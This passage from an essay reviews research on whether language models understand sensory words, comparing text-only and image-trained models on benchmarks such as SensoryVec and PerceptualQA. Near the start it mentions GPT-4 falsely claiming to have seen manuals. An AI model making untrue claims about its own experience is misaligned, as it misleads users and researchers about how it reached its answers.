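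ChatGPT's explanations are also hard to interpret. An explanation that appealed to the model's own experience of red would be false, as was GPT-4's claim to have seen manuals. Further training as an assistant often discourages such claims, so their absence doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

The failures on new and reversed metaphors are better evidence, but they come from GPT-3.5 (Stanford University, 2025), which OpenAI released in 2022. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Holyoak, 2023) reports that its successor, GPT-4, outperformed earlier models and could interpret unfamiliar metaphors from Serbian poetry. Those metaphors weren't chosen for their colours, and nobody seems to have repeated the colour study with a newer model and published the results. So far, the study shows a weakness of GPT-3.5, which may or may not come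 from never having seen a colour.

### Does training on images help?

With models, unlike people, researchers can compare two learners that are nearly the same except that one was trained on images. Developers made many image-trained models by taking a text-only model and training it further on images. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 models, including six such pairs, and found no clear benefit from images.

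Their first test, SensoryVec, uses 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes if its embedding of "small" is more similar to that of "little" than to that of "big", so guessing would score 50%. The text-only BERT had the highest overall score, 72.2%. VisualBERT, a version trained on images, scored 64.2%. In the newer pairs of models, the two scores were usually within a percentage point of each other.

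This test is harsh on embeddings because opposites appear in the same contexts. People write "the knife is sharp" and "the knife is blunt", but rarely "the knife is honed". Models also failed on words that share most of their letters, such as "sugarless" and "sugary". Neither kind of mistake has much to do with knowing what sharp or sweet things are like. Yang and colleagues also took the embeddings from each model's last layer. In the models that Loyola and colleagues studied, the match with human colour similarities had mostly disappeared at that layer.

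Even so, one result favours images. The image-trained CLIP had the best score of any model on visual words, at 75.4%, compared with 70.4% for BERT.

The second test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one, the model must pick the fruit with the roughest skin (pineapple, rather than persimmon, banana or pear). In another, it must pick how burgundy differs in hue from red (burgundy is more purplish). The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can answer them too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four pairs that took this test.

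| Text-only model | Score | Image-trained model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9 | 1.6 |

Yang and colleagues describe an average gain of 2.3 percentage points as no clear advantage, but all four gains are in the same direction, so it would be more accurate to say that images helped a little. One of the pairs is also mismatched, because Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct had extra training in following instructions and Qwen2-7B did not. The better comparison is with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 47.8%. This doubles that pair's gain to 3.2 points, with an increase of 5.9 points on visual questions and a fall of 3.6 on the others.

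People scored 86% overall, compared with 69% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models' shortfall was almost entirely in the visual questions. Of those 1,000 questions, 600 are about shapes, symbols and the positions of body parts. One asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after someone rotates it. A wrong answer to that question shows poor spatial reasoning rather than a poor grasp of a sensory word.

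On the 400 questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6%, GPT-4o scored 91.0% and people scored 88.0%. Qwen-Max, which the researchers classed as a text model, scored 87.9%, and the text-only Llama-3.1-405B scored 85.8%. The human score comes from seven graduate students, so small differences from it mean little. Still, a large model trained on text could answer these questions about as well as people who have those senses. The questions were about which of several familiar things is louder, rougher or more bitter, and people often write about such comparisons.

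People had more trouble with colour questions about hue, brightness and saturation, scoring only 66%. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on part of the benchmark, it answered every held-out question of this kind correctly. There were few of these questions, but sighted people often get them wrong, so the model's perfect score suggests that the expected answers follow a learnable rule rather than depend on what people see.

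### When pictures add something

Other studies have found larger benefits. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues in which image-trained models judged the similarity of concrete words better than BERT did. But they also cite a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that found no significant improvement on a range of tests, including questions about everyday physics. Among the results already described, CLIP beat a text-only model trained on the same captions at judging which of two things is colder, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely tied to sight. In the tests by Marjieh and colleagues, however, GPT-4 matched people best on the pitch of sounds, about which pictures give almost no information.

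The amount of text a model has read could explain much of this disagreement. In the comparison that used the same captions, the text-only model had read only captions, which seldom mention temperature. A picture of steam or snow gave CLIP information that it couldn't have got any other way. Qwen2-72B had read a great deal about steam and snow before its developers added any images, so it already knew much of what the pictures could teach it.

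The four pairs in the table fit this explanation, since the models with the lowest scores before image training gained the most. But four pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the models differ in size and design as well as in the amount of text they were trained on. A larger model may also learn more from the same text.

Images should help most where text is incomplete or misleading. Writers tend to leave out typical colours, such as the yellow of a ripe banana, and mention unusual ones, such as the green of an unripe banana, while photographs show both. A small model that gets the colour of bananas wrong might therefore benefit a great deal from photographs. A large model that already knows the colour of an axolotl would gain little on a quiz about animals, though it might still learn shades that nobody has described. PerceptualQA uses written questions with four short answer options,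 so it can't detect knowledge that is too fine to put into words.

How developers add the images probably matters too. Yang and colleagues blame the weak results partly on training with still pictures and short captions, which show how things look but not what happens when someone folds, lifts or tastes them. The models they tested in matched pairs had also learned most of their language before any training on pictures. Newer models such as Kimi K2.5 learn from text and images together, and a model that learns the word "red" alongside pictures of red things might connect them more closely. Kimi K2.5's developers don't appear to have released a text-only version for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of its knowledge of red comes from the pictures.
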